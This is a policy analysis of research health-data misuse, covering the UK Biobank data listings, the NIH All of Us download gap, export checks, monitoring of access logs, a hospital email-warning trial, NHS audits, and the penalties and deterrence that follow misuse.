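UK Biobank believes that the data came from the platform rather than from old downloads, which the 2024 move would have come too late to prevent. It says that in all three cases the people involved altered the files and then exported them as though they were results.

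The evidence for this varies. The participant codes identify a project, but the Second Xiangya project also held data it had downloaded years earlier, and the codes alone may not distinguish that data from a recent export. The evidence that Second Xiangya and Tongji data came from the platform is what the lead researchers told UK Biobank, which it cannot independently verify. There is no confession for the Beijing project. UK Biobank was reviewing platform logs going back to mid-2024, which might show whether the data was exported from the platform, although the logs may be incomplete. Platform exports are the most likely source, with some doubt about the second case.

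Several early reports need correcting in light of the committee's findings. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026), the technology minister, Ian Murray, blamed researchers with access, but two of the institutions later blamed people who were not registered on the project. The Next Web reported that the data included genomes, but the committee describes only tables, and nobody has been able to download the full sequences. Health Tech World said in *UK private health records advertised for sale on Alibaba, government confirms* (2026) that it understood there was no technical block on downloads, but there was a block that covered only the original files.

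It is also uncertain whether anyone bought the data. Collins said UK Biobank had been advised that there were no sales. But UK Biobank's contractor obtained participant records from one seller, and the lead researcher in Beijing obtained a dataset from another, so sellers were willing to hand over data. They could deliver files through a separate storage service, and the marketplace's records might not show a private deal. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that the data could include month and year of birth, one of the two facts the Guardian's reporter had used. At least one listing also offered diagnosis codes.

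Vetting applicants could not have stopped the postgraduate or the temporary employee, because neither had applied. The rule of one account per person did not stop them either. Multi-factor authentication helps against a stolen password, but much less when the account's owner is willing to share the code.

Barring researchers in China would have prevented these three listings, which were all traced to Chinese hospitals. Insurance Journal cites an earlier Guardian report that the security service MI5 had raised concerns about Chinese researchers' access and that the government approved it anyway. But a ban would also have shut out every honest researcher in China, apparently including the one who reported the sale, and it would not have stopped careless uploads from other countries. Knowing which institution had received which records helped UK Biobank trace the data quickly, which is an argument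 for vetting as a way to trace leaked data.

### The tick box at All of Us

NIH's All of Us programme stores health data about more than a million people on its own cloud platform, the Researcher Workbench, and its policy bars researchers from downloading detailed records.

FedScoop's *NIH database needs cybersecurity improvements, watchdog finds* reports that the inspector general of NIH's parent department found that authorised users could download participant data despite a prohibition. Users who tried to do so saw an alert stating that it was prohibited, but they could proceed by ticking a box just below the alert to certify that the download would comply with the programme's policies.

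The box warns people who do not know the rule and makes it hard for anyone who ticks it to claim ignorance later. But it cannot stop a thief, and someone in a hurry may tick it without reading. FedScoop does not report that anyone exploited the gap. The inspector general also found that the contractor running the data centre had rated its systems as moderate risk because NIH had not told it that genomic data had national security implications. NIH accepted all five of the audit's recommendations and had begun to act on them.

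At both All of Us and UK Biobank, a rule against exporting data looked on paper like a technical barrier. Data holders tend to use the same words for both, so "cannot download" may mean only "must not download". An auditor cannot tell which from the policy alone, but could find out in an afternoon by using an ordinary researcher's account to try to export a file of invented records, first unaltered and then renamed to look like a research result.

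### The closed platform

On 23 April 2026, UK Biobank suspended all access to the platform at the government's request. Collins announced a strict limit on the size of exported files, daily monitoring of exports for suspicious behaviour, and an automated checking system planned for around the end of the year. According to Health Tech World, he expected the upgrade to take three weeks.

A limit on file size is a crude way to separate research results from participants' records. A table with 30 four-character diagnosis codes for each of 500,000 participants takes up about 60 megabytes. A typical genetic study produces a line of statistics for each of perhaps ten million variants, which at 60 characters a line comes to about 600 megabytes. A limit high enough for geneticists to export their results would therefore also allow the export of half a million people's diagnoses, while one low enough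 to stop that table would block ordinary genetic research. A thief could also split the table into smaller files. Daily monitoring might reveal the pattern, but only after the first files had been exported.

The oversight committee did not rely on these measures and decided in June that the platform should stay closed until an export check was ready. Collins then gave researchers a plan for returning in stages from September, at first without being able to export anything. Staff would begin checking a limited number of exports by hand later in the year, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Under the committee's own, slower schedule, the automated system would be finished between April and June 2027.

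UK Biobank is also using the reopening to get old copies of its data deleted. Institutions regain access only if they have deleted the data from finished projects and completed their training and annual reports. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that new controls will block uploads from untrusted sources. By July, UK Biobank had stopped accepting requests for new exemptions from the download ban, according to its *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026).

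The September date slipped. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had found that the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank still needed approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. It was still waiting in mid-November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, mentions a staged reopening but does not confirm that researchers have regained access. There is therefore no record yet of how well the new export checks work.

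UK Biobank reported the incident to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April. *Biobank’s volunteer health data breach prompts UK data protection inquiries* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the regulator was making inquiries a week later. Its criminal investigators separately asked whether a third party had committed an offence. The regulator does not appear to have published a decision by late November.

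The fullest findings therefore come from UK Biobank itself. Its board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations, which include audits of deletion, a dedicated security team and outside research on how easily someone could identify participants. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The criticism is partly fair, because all five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, one as chair of the committee that oversees access, and UK Biobank's general counsel was the secretary. But the committee appointed an outside risk expert and published conclusions that embarrassed UK Biobank, including that its own monitoring had missed the listings.

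### What an export check can catch

Checking files is easier than checking people because the evidence of misuse, such as a column of participant codes, is often in the file. Mistakes also do less harm. Suppose researchers export 200,000 files a year, 20 of which contain participant records, and an automated check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 18 bad files and about 2,000 harmless ones. The proportion of false alarms is as high as in many screening tests for people, but a member of staff can open each flagged file and look. At ten minutes a file, this would take one person about nine weeks, and an honest researcher whose file was flagged would be delayed by a day or two rather than refused access.

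Careless users and deliberate sellers call for different controls.

| Control | Effect on a careless user | Effect on someone who wants to sell data |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against downloads, with training | Prevents some mistakes | Almost none |
| Block on downloading the original files | Leaves no local copy to lose or post | Easy to avoid by making an altered copy |
| Limit on file size | Stops some large accidental exports | Easy to avoid by splitting the file |
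| Check on every export | Catches records left among the results | Stops plain tables but may miss hidden data |

The committee believes that once a check is in place, a repeat of the incident "should no longer be possible". That is plausible for the same method, since the sellers seem to have exported ordinary tables, but a more skilled thief could disguise the data. Recording whether each of 500,000 people has a particular diagnosis takes 500,000 binary digits. The last three decimal digits of a number can carry about ten of these, so about 50,000 numbers could hide them all, and a genetic results file contains millions of numbers. Rounding the exported figures would make this harder, but would also make them somewhat less useful for research.

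AI models pose a similar problem. The committee warns that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them in response to certain prompts. An exported model is a large file of numbers with no readable rows, so an inspector who looks for participant codes will find none. The data holder would have to either test whether the model can repeat its training data or keep the model on the platform.

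An export check cannot stop people from sharing copies that have already left the platform. Leaks onto GitHub may therefore continue for some time after the platform reopens, and they would not be evidence that the new check had failed.

### What the controls cost

Wellcome, a medical charity, gave UK Biobank £20 million to set up the platform. UK Biobank estimates that checking exports by hand at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, which would cost over £4 million a year, assuming £50,000 each. The automated system looks cheap by comparison, with a contract listed at about £2 million on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026), but some staff will still have to review the files it flags.

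Researchers also have to pay for computing on the platform and rebuild methods that worked on their own machines. In The Transmitter's *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists*, a researcher who had spent a month planning an analysis describes having to stop and wait for training after the 2024 change. Scientists who work with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank responded with exemptions, and by 2026 about 200 institutions had permission to keep downloading data, although the platform was meant to end such copying.

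A closed system also makes all researchers depend on one access point. When UK Biobank shut the platform, it emailed 28,582 researchers and terminated running analyses. Some researchers warned that they would miss thesis deadlines or milestones for funded projects. UK Biobank waived storage charges and extended all projects by six months. Researchers who still held permitted downloads could presumably keep working, so the closure most affected those who had moved to the safer system.

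These drawbacks suggest that controls should match the data, but they do not justify letting researchers download half a million people's health records again. A data holder could let researchers export heavily summarised tables quickly, hold back anything with one row per person, and give researchers who work with images suitable tools before withdrawing their copies.

### Misuse inside the system

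Some misuse doesn't require exporting records. An export check would probably have allowed Pesta's averages, and it would also allow a single number that an academic partner sent to answer a company's commercial question.

A researcher can also identify a participant without exporting any data. The Guardian's reporter needed only a birth month, an operation and a set of records to search. An approved researcher who knows the same facts about a neighbour could run that search inside the platform and read the neighbour's psychiatric history on screen. The neighbour would never know, and the only trace would be in the platform's logs. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, argues that remote analysis cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users, although it reduces the risk of breaches.

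## Monitoring how approved people use their access

If a researcher looks up a neighbour inside a closed platform, only the platform's logs record the search, so someone has to read the logs for them to protect anyone. Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. Doctors and nurses may need almost any patient's record at short notice, so hospitals cannot lock most of them out and instead rely on detecting afterwards who opened records without a reason.

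### From log entry to decision

A typical log entry records the account, the time, the computer, the record or file, and what the user did with it, such as viewing or exporting. A large hospital produces far too many entries for people to read, so software picks out a few. The simplest software applies fixed rules. One rule might flag anyone who opens the record of a patient they are not treating, and another might flag staff who share the patient's surname or home address. A statistical model learns what is normal for each job and flags departures from it, such as a physiotherapist reading maternity notes at three in the morning. Rules are easier to explain to the person accused, but they find only what somebody anticipated. Models can catch new patterns, but they also flag honest people whose work has changed.

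A flag means only that the software classified an access as suspicious. A reviewer then checks the records for an innocent reason, such as a referral or a shift the employee covered for a colleague. If there is none, the reviewer asks the employee or their manager.

### The hospital email trial

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested what happens when a hospital tells employees that it has noticed them opening records without permission. From January to July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. All were professional medical staff, so they had passed the centre's checks. The centre forbids staff to look up relatives, friends or co-workers without written authorisation.

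The centre emailed 219 of the 444 on the night of the access. The email said that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email. The centre waited until the trial ended, then disciplined everyone under its usual policy.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
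| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Further accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Some of the employees who heard nothing kept going back for months. Of their 326 further accesses, 88 came within ten days of the first and 56 came more than 90 days after it.

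It is unclear whether the trial was randomized. The paper's title calls it nonrandomized, but its text says that the centre chose at random whom to email. Veeva's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the registry entry, also calls it a randomized trial. If something other than chance decided who got the email, such as the employee's department, the two groups may have differed from the start, but the choice would have to be very lopsided to produce results as far apart as 2% and 40%. The registry entry describes the trial in the past tense and gives the final number of employees, so somebody wrote or revised it afterwards, and it is no evidence that the researchers had settled on this outcome in advance. The paper's description of its statistics also mentions comparing Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals, which is presumably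 left over from another article, but this does not change the counts.

One of the researchers, Nick Culbertson, had a commercial interest in the result. He was the chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists Protenus as the trial's lead sponsor. Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* opens by describing the intervention as 95% effective in reducing unauthorised access, and only then mentions repeat offences.

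The distinction matters because all 444 employees had already opened a record before any email went out. At the control group's rate, there would have been about 1,090 unauthorised accesses in those seven months if nobody had been emailed. If everybody had been emailed, there would have been about 450, which is 58% fewer. The number of times an employee intruded on a new patient would have fallen much less, from about 470 to 444, because nearly all the repeats involved a patient whose record the employee had already opened. News of the emails may have deterred other staff from a first unauthorised access, but the trial did not measure that.

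The trial also does not compare monitoring with no monitoring, because the centre logged both groups and warned only one. Of the employees who were not warned, 40% broke the access rules again. The scenario experiments by Vance, Lowry and Eggett had suggested that people are less willing to break access rules when they know about logging and audits, and this trial adds evidence of actual behaviour. It cannot separate the effect of fear of being caught from the effect of being reminded of the rule. It may also slightly overstate the effect of warnings, because a warned employee could have asked a colleague to look instead, and the system would not have counted that as a repeat.

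It is uncertain how far the result applies to researchers. Someone who looks up an ex-partner's illness has little to gain from looking again and could lose their job. A person selling data has more to gain, and a warning might only teach them to hide the activity better. An early warning email seems more promising for researchers who drift outside their approved purpose, because they often don't intend to deceive anyone.

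Jiang and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in other settings, and it needs repeating at other hospitals and in a research database. Even if warnings only halved the share of people who reoffend, from 40% to 20%, a repeat study would probably need only about 80 people in each group to detect the effect. Breach statistics cannot replace such studies. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (2026) counts 6,612 breaches that American health organisations reported between October 2009 and December 2025, and classes 1,483 of them as unauthorised access or disclosure. But the count includes only breaches that affected at least 500 people, so it would miss an employee who opened one patient's record 50 times.

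### Audits of organisations that hold NHS data

When a data holder hands over copies of its data, logs are of limited use to it because the recipient keeps the logs. NHS England, which supplies health records to universities, hospitals and companies under contract, therefore audits some recipients. According to its *Data Sharing Audits*, the auditors check whether an organisation meets the terms of its contract and data sharing agreement and follows its own policies, then publish a report with a risk rating.

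In May 2022 the medical journal BMJ reported on seven years of these audits, which NHS Digital carried out at the time. According to a summary on the blog of Digital Guardian, a security company, NHS Digital had audited 33 organisations in the previous 12 months, and all of them had breached their agreements. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline had breached its agreement in ten ways, and the auditors rated it high risk before later lowering the rating to low.

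The worst case in Patient Safety Learning's *Hundreds of organisations breached patient data rules reveals BMJ* involved Virgin Care, a private healthcare company. Local NHS commissioners had given it identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. It was processing records on mental health and learning disabilities without a data sharing contract, at an address nobody had agreed to. The company kept auditors out for several weeks and refused to delete the data. Virgin Care said it had robust data protection.

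The failure rate of 33 out of 33 is based on a broad definition of failure. NHS England records an "agreement nonconformity" whenever a recipient fails to meet any requirement, and warns that this does not necessarily mean anyone broke data protection law or put data at risk. For example, a recipient would be recorded as nonconforming if it stored data at a second site that was just as secure as the agreed one.

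Nine reports in NHS England's *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) record 15 agreement nonconformities across six audits. The auditors rated two of the nine as medium risk and seven as low. The 15 findings fall into the following groups.

| What the finding concerned | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use the data, or where and how | 3 | An Oxford department's data had been processed outside the UK |
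| Logging | 1 | A hospital trust in Hull had not switched on its file-access logs |
| Oversight of organisations the recipient shares data with | 2 | The Oxford department did not audit them |
| Telling NHS England about changes or breaches | 2 | A Leeds procedure did not require staff to report a breach at once |
| Records, notices and contracts | 7 | A company's data protection registration number was invalid |

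Most of these are administrative lapses, but the first two groups matter more. NHS England (2026) found that access to the data at Hull did not match the agreement, and without file logs the trust could not readily establish who had opened which files. It also found that a platform run by the analytics company Beamtree let hospitals download their own patients' records, which the agreement did not mention. At Barts, a London hospital trust, NHS England found that unauthorised people could open the folder that held the data. The trust's IT staff fixed this during the audit, which suggests that they could easily have fixed it earlier if anyone had checked.

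Three of the nine NHS audits had a finding in the first two groups. NIH, which relies mainly on researchers' own reports, recorded one violation for every 1,100 approvals. The two rates are not directly comparable, because an NHS audit covers a whole organisation's arrangements rather than a single approval. The auditors also may not choose organisations at random, and nine is a small number. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a data holder finds many more problems by auditing than by relying on researchers' reports.

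Even these audits rely partly on what organisations tell the auditors. All nine reports record, in nearly the same words, that the organisation "confirmed" it used the data only for the agreed purposes. The auditors interviewed staff by video and examined a sample of activities. They could easily notice a missing policy, but they would probably not have detected a researcher who ran an extra analysis and kept quiet about it. At Hull, they had no file logs to check the trust's answer against.

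### How much people had reported themselves

The audit reports do not systematically record which problems the organisations had already disclosed, so readers cannot calculate from them what share self-reporting misses. But NHS England says that the Oxford department had not notified it of the processing abroad. In four of the nine audits, the organisation's procedure for handling incidents did not match NHS England's requirements for reporting them. An employee who followed such a procedure could still have failed to tell NHS England in time.

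Organisations with access to NHS patient data must also publish a self-assessment against ten security standards. The Data Security and Protection Toolkit's *BEAMTREE UK* shows that the company declared "Standards Met" in November 2024. The company's audit in May 2026 found four nonconformities, three with its agreement and one with its own policy. The Toolkit's *Hull University Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust* gives the trust's status in July 2025 as "Approaching standards", so the trust had acknowledged falling short before its audit. Both the assessments and the audits can be accurate, because the assessments cover general security while the audits cover a particular agreement. But readers could not have learned from Hull's published status that its file logs were off.

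Reports to the regulator also look low. The Information Commissioner's Office counted 153 reports of unauthorised access in a year from organisations with "NHS" in their name (ICO, 2023). The single medical centre in the email trial identified 444 snooping employees in seven months. These counts are not directly comparable, because one report can cover several people. Organisations also score each breach for severity, and the reporting tool does not pass minor ones to the regulator (NHS England, *Guidance for IG professionals*). Even so, staff across the whole NHS are unlikely to have snooped less than staff at one medical centre. Many incidents probably go unnoticed or stay inside the organisation.

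Some breaches last more than a year. medConfidential lists a data coordinator at a hospital in Stoke who opened 398 patients' records over 18 months, and an NHS support unit that failed to notice for more than 18 months that data was being processed outside the European Economic Area. Access can also continue after permission for it has ended. News Sniffer's *NHS patient data audit uncovers 'significant lapses' in confidentiality* describes a 2014 review which found that eight research programmes were still receiving death records without approval, and that a ninth had no legal authority for the identifiable data it received. Those were failures by the data holder, and monitoring the researchers would not have exposed them.

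### False alarms

Jiang and colleagues report that all the unauthorised accesses in their trial later proved to be genuine breaches. Either the software raised no false alarms, or they counted only the flags that a review confirmed. The second seems more likely, and would leave the number of false alarms unknown.

That number could be large. Suppose a hospital's staff open a million records a month, 100 of them wrongly, and a rule flags 90% of the wrongful accesses and 0.5% of the rest. It would produce 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than five full-time staff. The hospital could add a second condition, such as that the employee and the patient share an address or workplace. This might cut the false flags to 100 but catch only 40 of the wrongful accesses, because it would miss people who look up strangers. medConfidential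 mentions two NHS employees whose employer disciplined them for reading the singer Ed Sheeran's records, and such a condition is unlikely to have caught them.

Automatic emails reduce the work a false alarm creates, because the employee can answer in a minute and nobody has to investigate first. But a nurse who receives a mistaken warning every week will soon stop reading the warnings. The 95% figure may therefore depend on the warnings having been rare and nearly always right.

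### Privacy and honest research

People may resent monitoring because it collects information about them. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a 2019 survey of staff at one medical centre in Taiwan, asked how likely they were to follow the rules on patient records. The more monitoring staff perceived, the less their belief that punishment was certain affected their intention to comply. The paper recommends monitoring in the least intrusive way possible. Resentment isn't the only possible explanation for this result, though. People who feel closely watched may already intend to comply, so the prospect of punishment would add little. The survey also relied on volunteers and measured their stated intentions, whereas the email trial recorded behaviour.

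Researchers also have reason to be uneasy because a detailed log of their work reveals their unpublished ideas. A reviewer from the same field could learn which hypothesis a rival is testing. Someone studying a contentious subject, such as the side effects of a popular drug, might avoid an exploratory analysis that would look bad out of context. The hospital trial cannot show how often researchers would avoid such analyses, because patients gain nothing when staff read records without a legitimate reason, whereas an unusual research query may lead to a discovery.

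A data holder can limit how much monitoring exposes researchers' ideas by choosing what to record. Logs of logins, files opened and results exported would reveal most borrowed accounts and bulk copying but little about those ideas. Keystroke records, which the Scottish facilities keep, reveal far more. The data holder could collect these detailed records but open them only after activity is flagged, and have someone outside the researcher's field read them.

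### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

Hospital software can simply check whether an employee who opened a record was treating the patient. Research databases have no equivalent check, because an approved researcher may legitimately analyse every row. Software monitoring a research database can compare activity with the approved project and flag a file the project doesn't need, a login from an unexpected country or a sudden rise in exports, but much misuse involves none of these.

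The search for a neighbour, for example, would look like routine work, because epidemiologists regularly select everyone born in a certain month who had a certain operation. A rule could flag any query that returns a single person, but programmers often print one row to check that their code works. Bryan Pesta's analysis would have looked ordinary too, since comparing test scores with genetic data was close to what he had permission to do. A reviewer would have had to understand both the statistics and the approved proposal to recognise the misuse. Someone stealing data can stay below any threshold by exporting a little at a time, and someone who copies figures from the screen by hand may leave no trace of the copying.

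Monitoring also stops where the data holder's system stops, so it reveals nothing about files that researchers have downloaded, as they could from NIH.

### Whose name is in the log

A log records which account was used, but the person using it may not be the account's owner. *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer* describes a hospital audit in which 18 of 36 unattended computers were unlocked. After an improvement campaign, 15 of 62 were still unlocked. Anyone walking past could have opened a record under someone else's name. At UK Biobank, two institutions said that people who were not registered on the project had borrowed a registered colleague's login, so the log would have shown an approved researcher working on an approved project.

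Verified identities also make monitoring useful because most monitoring rules depend on knowing who someone is. Software cannot flag an employee for reading a relative's record unless it knows the employee's name or address, and it cannot flag a researcher for opening the wrong file without a list of who belongs to which project. The process of granting access should produce that information, but organisations do not always keep it up to date. NHS England found that staff at Leeds approved access to the secure research environment informally, with no documented process, and that a Bristol environment used by accredited researchers had no system for checking whether accounts were dormant. Sudden activity on the account of someone who left a year ago is one of the clearest signs of misuse, but software can only detect it if someone has recorded that the person left.

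To monitor approved people, the data holder needs each person's confirmed name, current employer and list of approved projects. References, debts and travel history add almost nothing. The data holder also has to tie each account to one person, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and locking idle screens quickly. Promptly emailing warnings to the account's owner also helps. An owner who gets a warning about a record they never opened learns that someone else is using their login, and an owner who lent out their login learns that the access was logged under their name.

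## Penalties after misuse

A data holder that traces misuse to a particular researcher can warn them, order retraining, require them to destroy any copies, or suspend their access. Heavier penalties depend on other bodies. A funder can refuse grants, an employer can dismiss the researcher, a regulator can fine the institution, and a court can impose a prison sentence.

The UK Data Service publishes its penalties in advance, ranging from retraining, through suspensions of four, six and twelve months, to a permanent ban from using anything it holds. Its policy is to disregard the consequences of a suspension, such as a research contract the person can no longer fulfil. If a researcher shares the most sensitive data with unauthorised people, the listed penalties include a permanent loss of data access and of grants from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. The researcher's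 whole institution can also lose both for five years. Under UK LLC's *Rules for researchers*, which govern a British collection of linked health studies, a breach puts access at risk for the researcher's team and organisation. UK data protection law also allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever is greater.

### How long NIH suspends people

NIH's case list includes 17 violations that approved users committed up to July 2018. Fourteen led to fixed-length suspensions, which averaged about four months. The longest known suspension, Pesta's, came later and lasted three years.

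| What the user did | Cases | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the approved request | 5 | 3 months each |
| Research outside the request that also conflicted with the dataset's restrictions | 2 | 6 months each |
| Broke a publication embargo | 4 | 6 months in three cases, none in one |
| Put data on a file-sharing site, where unapproved people downloaded it | 1 | 6 months |
| Put participants' information on a public website | 1 | 3 months |
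| Put data on a commercial cloud service | 1 | 2 months |
| Emailed unencrypted files to other approved users | 1 | 1 month |
| Gave data to a journal's editors | 1 | None |
| Downloaded data again after changing employer | 1 | None |

NIH warned the researcher who had changed employers that another violation could lead to suspension. It asked the journal to destroy its copy and had the trainee who broke an embargo withdraw a conference abstract.

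NIH treated similar cases alike, at least for research outside the approved request. But it gave researchers a six-month penalty for publishing too early and only a three-month penalty for putting participants' information on a public website, which is harder to explain. NIH may have wanted to reassure the scientists whom embargoes protect, since the database depends on their submissions. After one embargo breach, it published an editorial in the same journal about the importance of the policy.

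NIH penalised a smaller share of violations in the later period, but it may not have become more lenient overall. GAO found that NIH had imposed penalties in eight of the 40 violations from July 2018 to May 2024 and none in 21. Nine were still under investigation in September 2024, and GAO linked the other two to an NIH error. NIH therefore imposed penalties in eight of 31 finished cases (26%), compared with 14 suspensions in 38 earlier cases (37%). But the later violations include ten missing citations. If NIH closed all ten without a penalty, it penalised eight of the other 21 finished cases, or 38%. However, those eight penalties include orders to draw up a remediation plan as well as suspensions, while the earlier figure counts only suspensions.

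### Fines and prison

Criminal law allows much heavier penalties. Two American and two British laws set the main penalties for disclosing confidential statistics. Title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Public Printing and Documents*) covers information that federal agencies collect for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality. Title 13, which the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) summarises, covers census records. In Britain, the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* protects information held by the national statistics board, and the *Digital Economy Act 2017* protects other government records released for research.

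| Law | Who can commit the offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US, Title 44 | Staff and agents who have sworn to protect the data | 5 years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both |
| US, Title 13 | Current and former sworn staff, including sworn researchers | 5 years, a $5,000 fine, or both (another law may allow a larger fine) |
| UK, 2007 Act | Anyone who received the information from the board, directly or indirectly | 2 years, a fine, or both |
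| UK, 2017 Act | Anyone who received the information directly or indirectly and discloses it knowingly or recklessly | 2 years, a fine, or both |

The American maximum penalties are higher, but the British laws cover more people. If a sworn researcher gives confidential records to a friend and the friend posts them online, the Title 44 offence covers the researcher but not the friend, who took no oath. The British offences could cover both if the records identify someone, though the 2007 Act excuses a person who reasonably believed the records did not.

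All four offences concern disclosure, which is only one kind of misuse. An economist who used wage records for an unapproved study of divorce, but revealed nobody's identity, would break the terms of access without committing any of these offences. So would a researcher who looked up a neighbour and told no one.

There appears to be no publicly known prosecution of a researcher under any of these four provisions. ONS has said it will always seek prosecution under the 2007 Act unless the disclosure was unintentional and self-reported, or the person clearly had a reasonable belief that it identified nobody. ONS may not have learned of any deliberate disclosure. A case may also have attracted no publicity, or officials may have settled for a ban because they could not prove what the researcher knew.

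At least one researcher has gone to prison under a different law, the US health privacy law. Huping Zhou worked at the UCLA School of Medicine and had access to its hospital patients' records. On 29 October 2003 he learned that UCLA intended to dismiss him for poor performance. That night he read the medical records of his supervisor and other colleagues, and over three weeks he opened patient records 323 times, mostly those of celebrities. In April 2010 he was sentenced to four months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, *Ex-UCLA Healthcare Employee Sentenced to Federal Prison*, 2010). He was the first person in the US imprisoned under that law only for reading records without a valid reason. There was no evidence that he had tried to sell anything.

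Zhou's case involved treatment records, not a research dataset, so it is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a data archive's users. It does show that criminal punishment can be slow, since Zhou was sentenced more than six years after the offence. He also admitted reading patients' information on four occasions after his employment had formally ended, which UCLA could have prevented by closing his account.

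### Whether penalties deter

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews research on deterrence and concludes that the certainty of a penalty affects behaviour most, its speed next and its severity least. Even certainty usually has a weak effect. In a study of drug laws that he cites, the perceived risk of drug use explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people used drugs.

Deterrence depends on the risk of punishment people perceive, which may be far from the true risk. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised they were still unlikely to be caught. He also cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no effect. NIH suspended 14 of the 17 users it caught before 2018, so a violation carried a 30% risk of suspension only if NIH detected at least about 36% of violations. Nobody knows whether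 it did. Researchers may overestimate the risk, but a data holder that relies on this will deter fewer of them once they learn the true risk.

Given these findings, a 50% chance of losing $20,000 probably deters more than a 1% chance of losing $1 million, even though the expected loss is the same. Severity still matters, because a trivial penalty will deter few people even if it is certain. Most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact, according to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025).

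Most of this evidence concerns ordinary crime, and professionals may respond differently because they have careers to lose. *Deterrence*, a chapter in a series on criminal justice reform, attributes part of the effect of certainty to informal consequences, such as other people's disapproval. A scientist who is found out can lose collaborators, a promotion or a job even if the official penalty is mild, so raising the chance of discovery should matter even more than lengthening the suspension. But colleagues can disapprove only if they hear about the case, and NIH's list names nobody. A researcher could apparently serve a six-month suspension without anyone outside the institution knowing.

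The closest evidence on professionals comes from studies of whether employees follow their employers' computer security rules. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, a meta-analysis of 25 such studies, found that compliance was only weakly linked to punishment and rewards, and more strongly linked to employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs. Such studies mostly rely on people's reports of their own behaviour or intentions, so they may miss the effect of a real penalty on somebody who has just been caught. In the hospital email trial, where the response was mild but came the same night, hardly any of the warned employees reoffended.

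The effect of penalties also depends on the motive for the misuse. Tyler reports that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not for crimes committed in the heat of the moment. On that basis, penalties should deter a researcher thinking of selling data more than one who, like Zhou, has just learned that he will lose his job. Penalties can also make careless people more careful, but they can't deter people from mistakes they don't know they are making.

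Tyler also finds that people are influenced more by whether they see an authority as legitimate than by fear of punishment, and that this perception depends largely on fair procedures. This supports Ritchie and Welpton's friendlier approach. Punishment may undermine legitimacy, though not inevitably. In one trial, police who focused on high-crime areas and had been trained to treat people fairly both reduced crime and gained legitimacy. A data holder could likewise hear the researcher's side, give reasons for its decision and treat similar cases alike. The UK Data Service allows an appeal, but the director who hears it may increase the penalty as well as reduce it.

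### Data that nobody can recall

Penalties come after the harm, which is an obvious objection to relying on them. In one case, NIH had an abstract withdrawn before a conference, which largely undid the violation. In another, three unapproved people downloaded data from a file-sharing site, and NIH could only ask them to destroy their copies. NIH says it confirmed that they did but doesn't explain how, and no confirmation can rule out a copy that someone failed to mention.

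A penalty is meant to prevent the next misuse by deterring other people and keeping the offender away from the data, but both effects are weakest where the damage would be greatest. If a thief cares only about money and has a one in ten chance of being caught, a $250,000 fine that is certain to follow discovery would deter the theft only if the data were worth less than $25,000 to the thief. The threat of prison adds some deterrence, but research on the severity of punishment suggests that it adds less than one might hope.

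Suspending access has little effect on a researcher who has already downloaded the data. NIH's list records that the user destroyed their copy in only four of the 14 suspensions. NIH may have required destruction in other cases without saying so. If it did not, a researcher suspended for three months could have kept working on their copy.

Penalties are better suited to unapproved studies and early publication, which a data holder can often stop or correct, than to the theft of half a million health records. To deal with such a theft, the data holder has to prevent the records from being copied.

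### Punishing people who report themselves

Harsh penalties may also make misuse harder to find, because data holders learn about much of it from the people responsible. Let *R* be the penalty for reporting one's own mistake, *S* the penalty for hiding it, and *q* the chance that someone discovers a hidden one. A researcher who thinks only about penalties will report when

*R* < *q* × *S*

Before 2018, NIH suspended all three users it lists as having reported themselves, for two, three and six months. The three-month suspension went to a user who had gone outside the approved request. Four others who had done so also got three months, and NIH does not describe them as reporting themselves. If NIH had a 10% chance of discovering the violation anyway, staying silent would have meant a shorter suspension on average, unless the penalty for hiding it exceeded 30 months. Only Pesta's suspension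 is known to have been that long.

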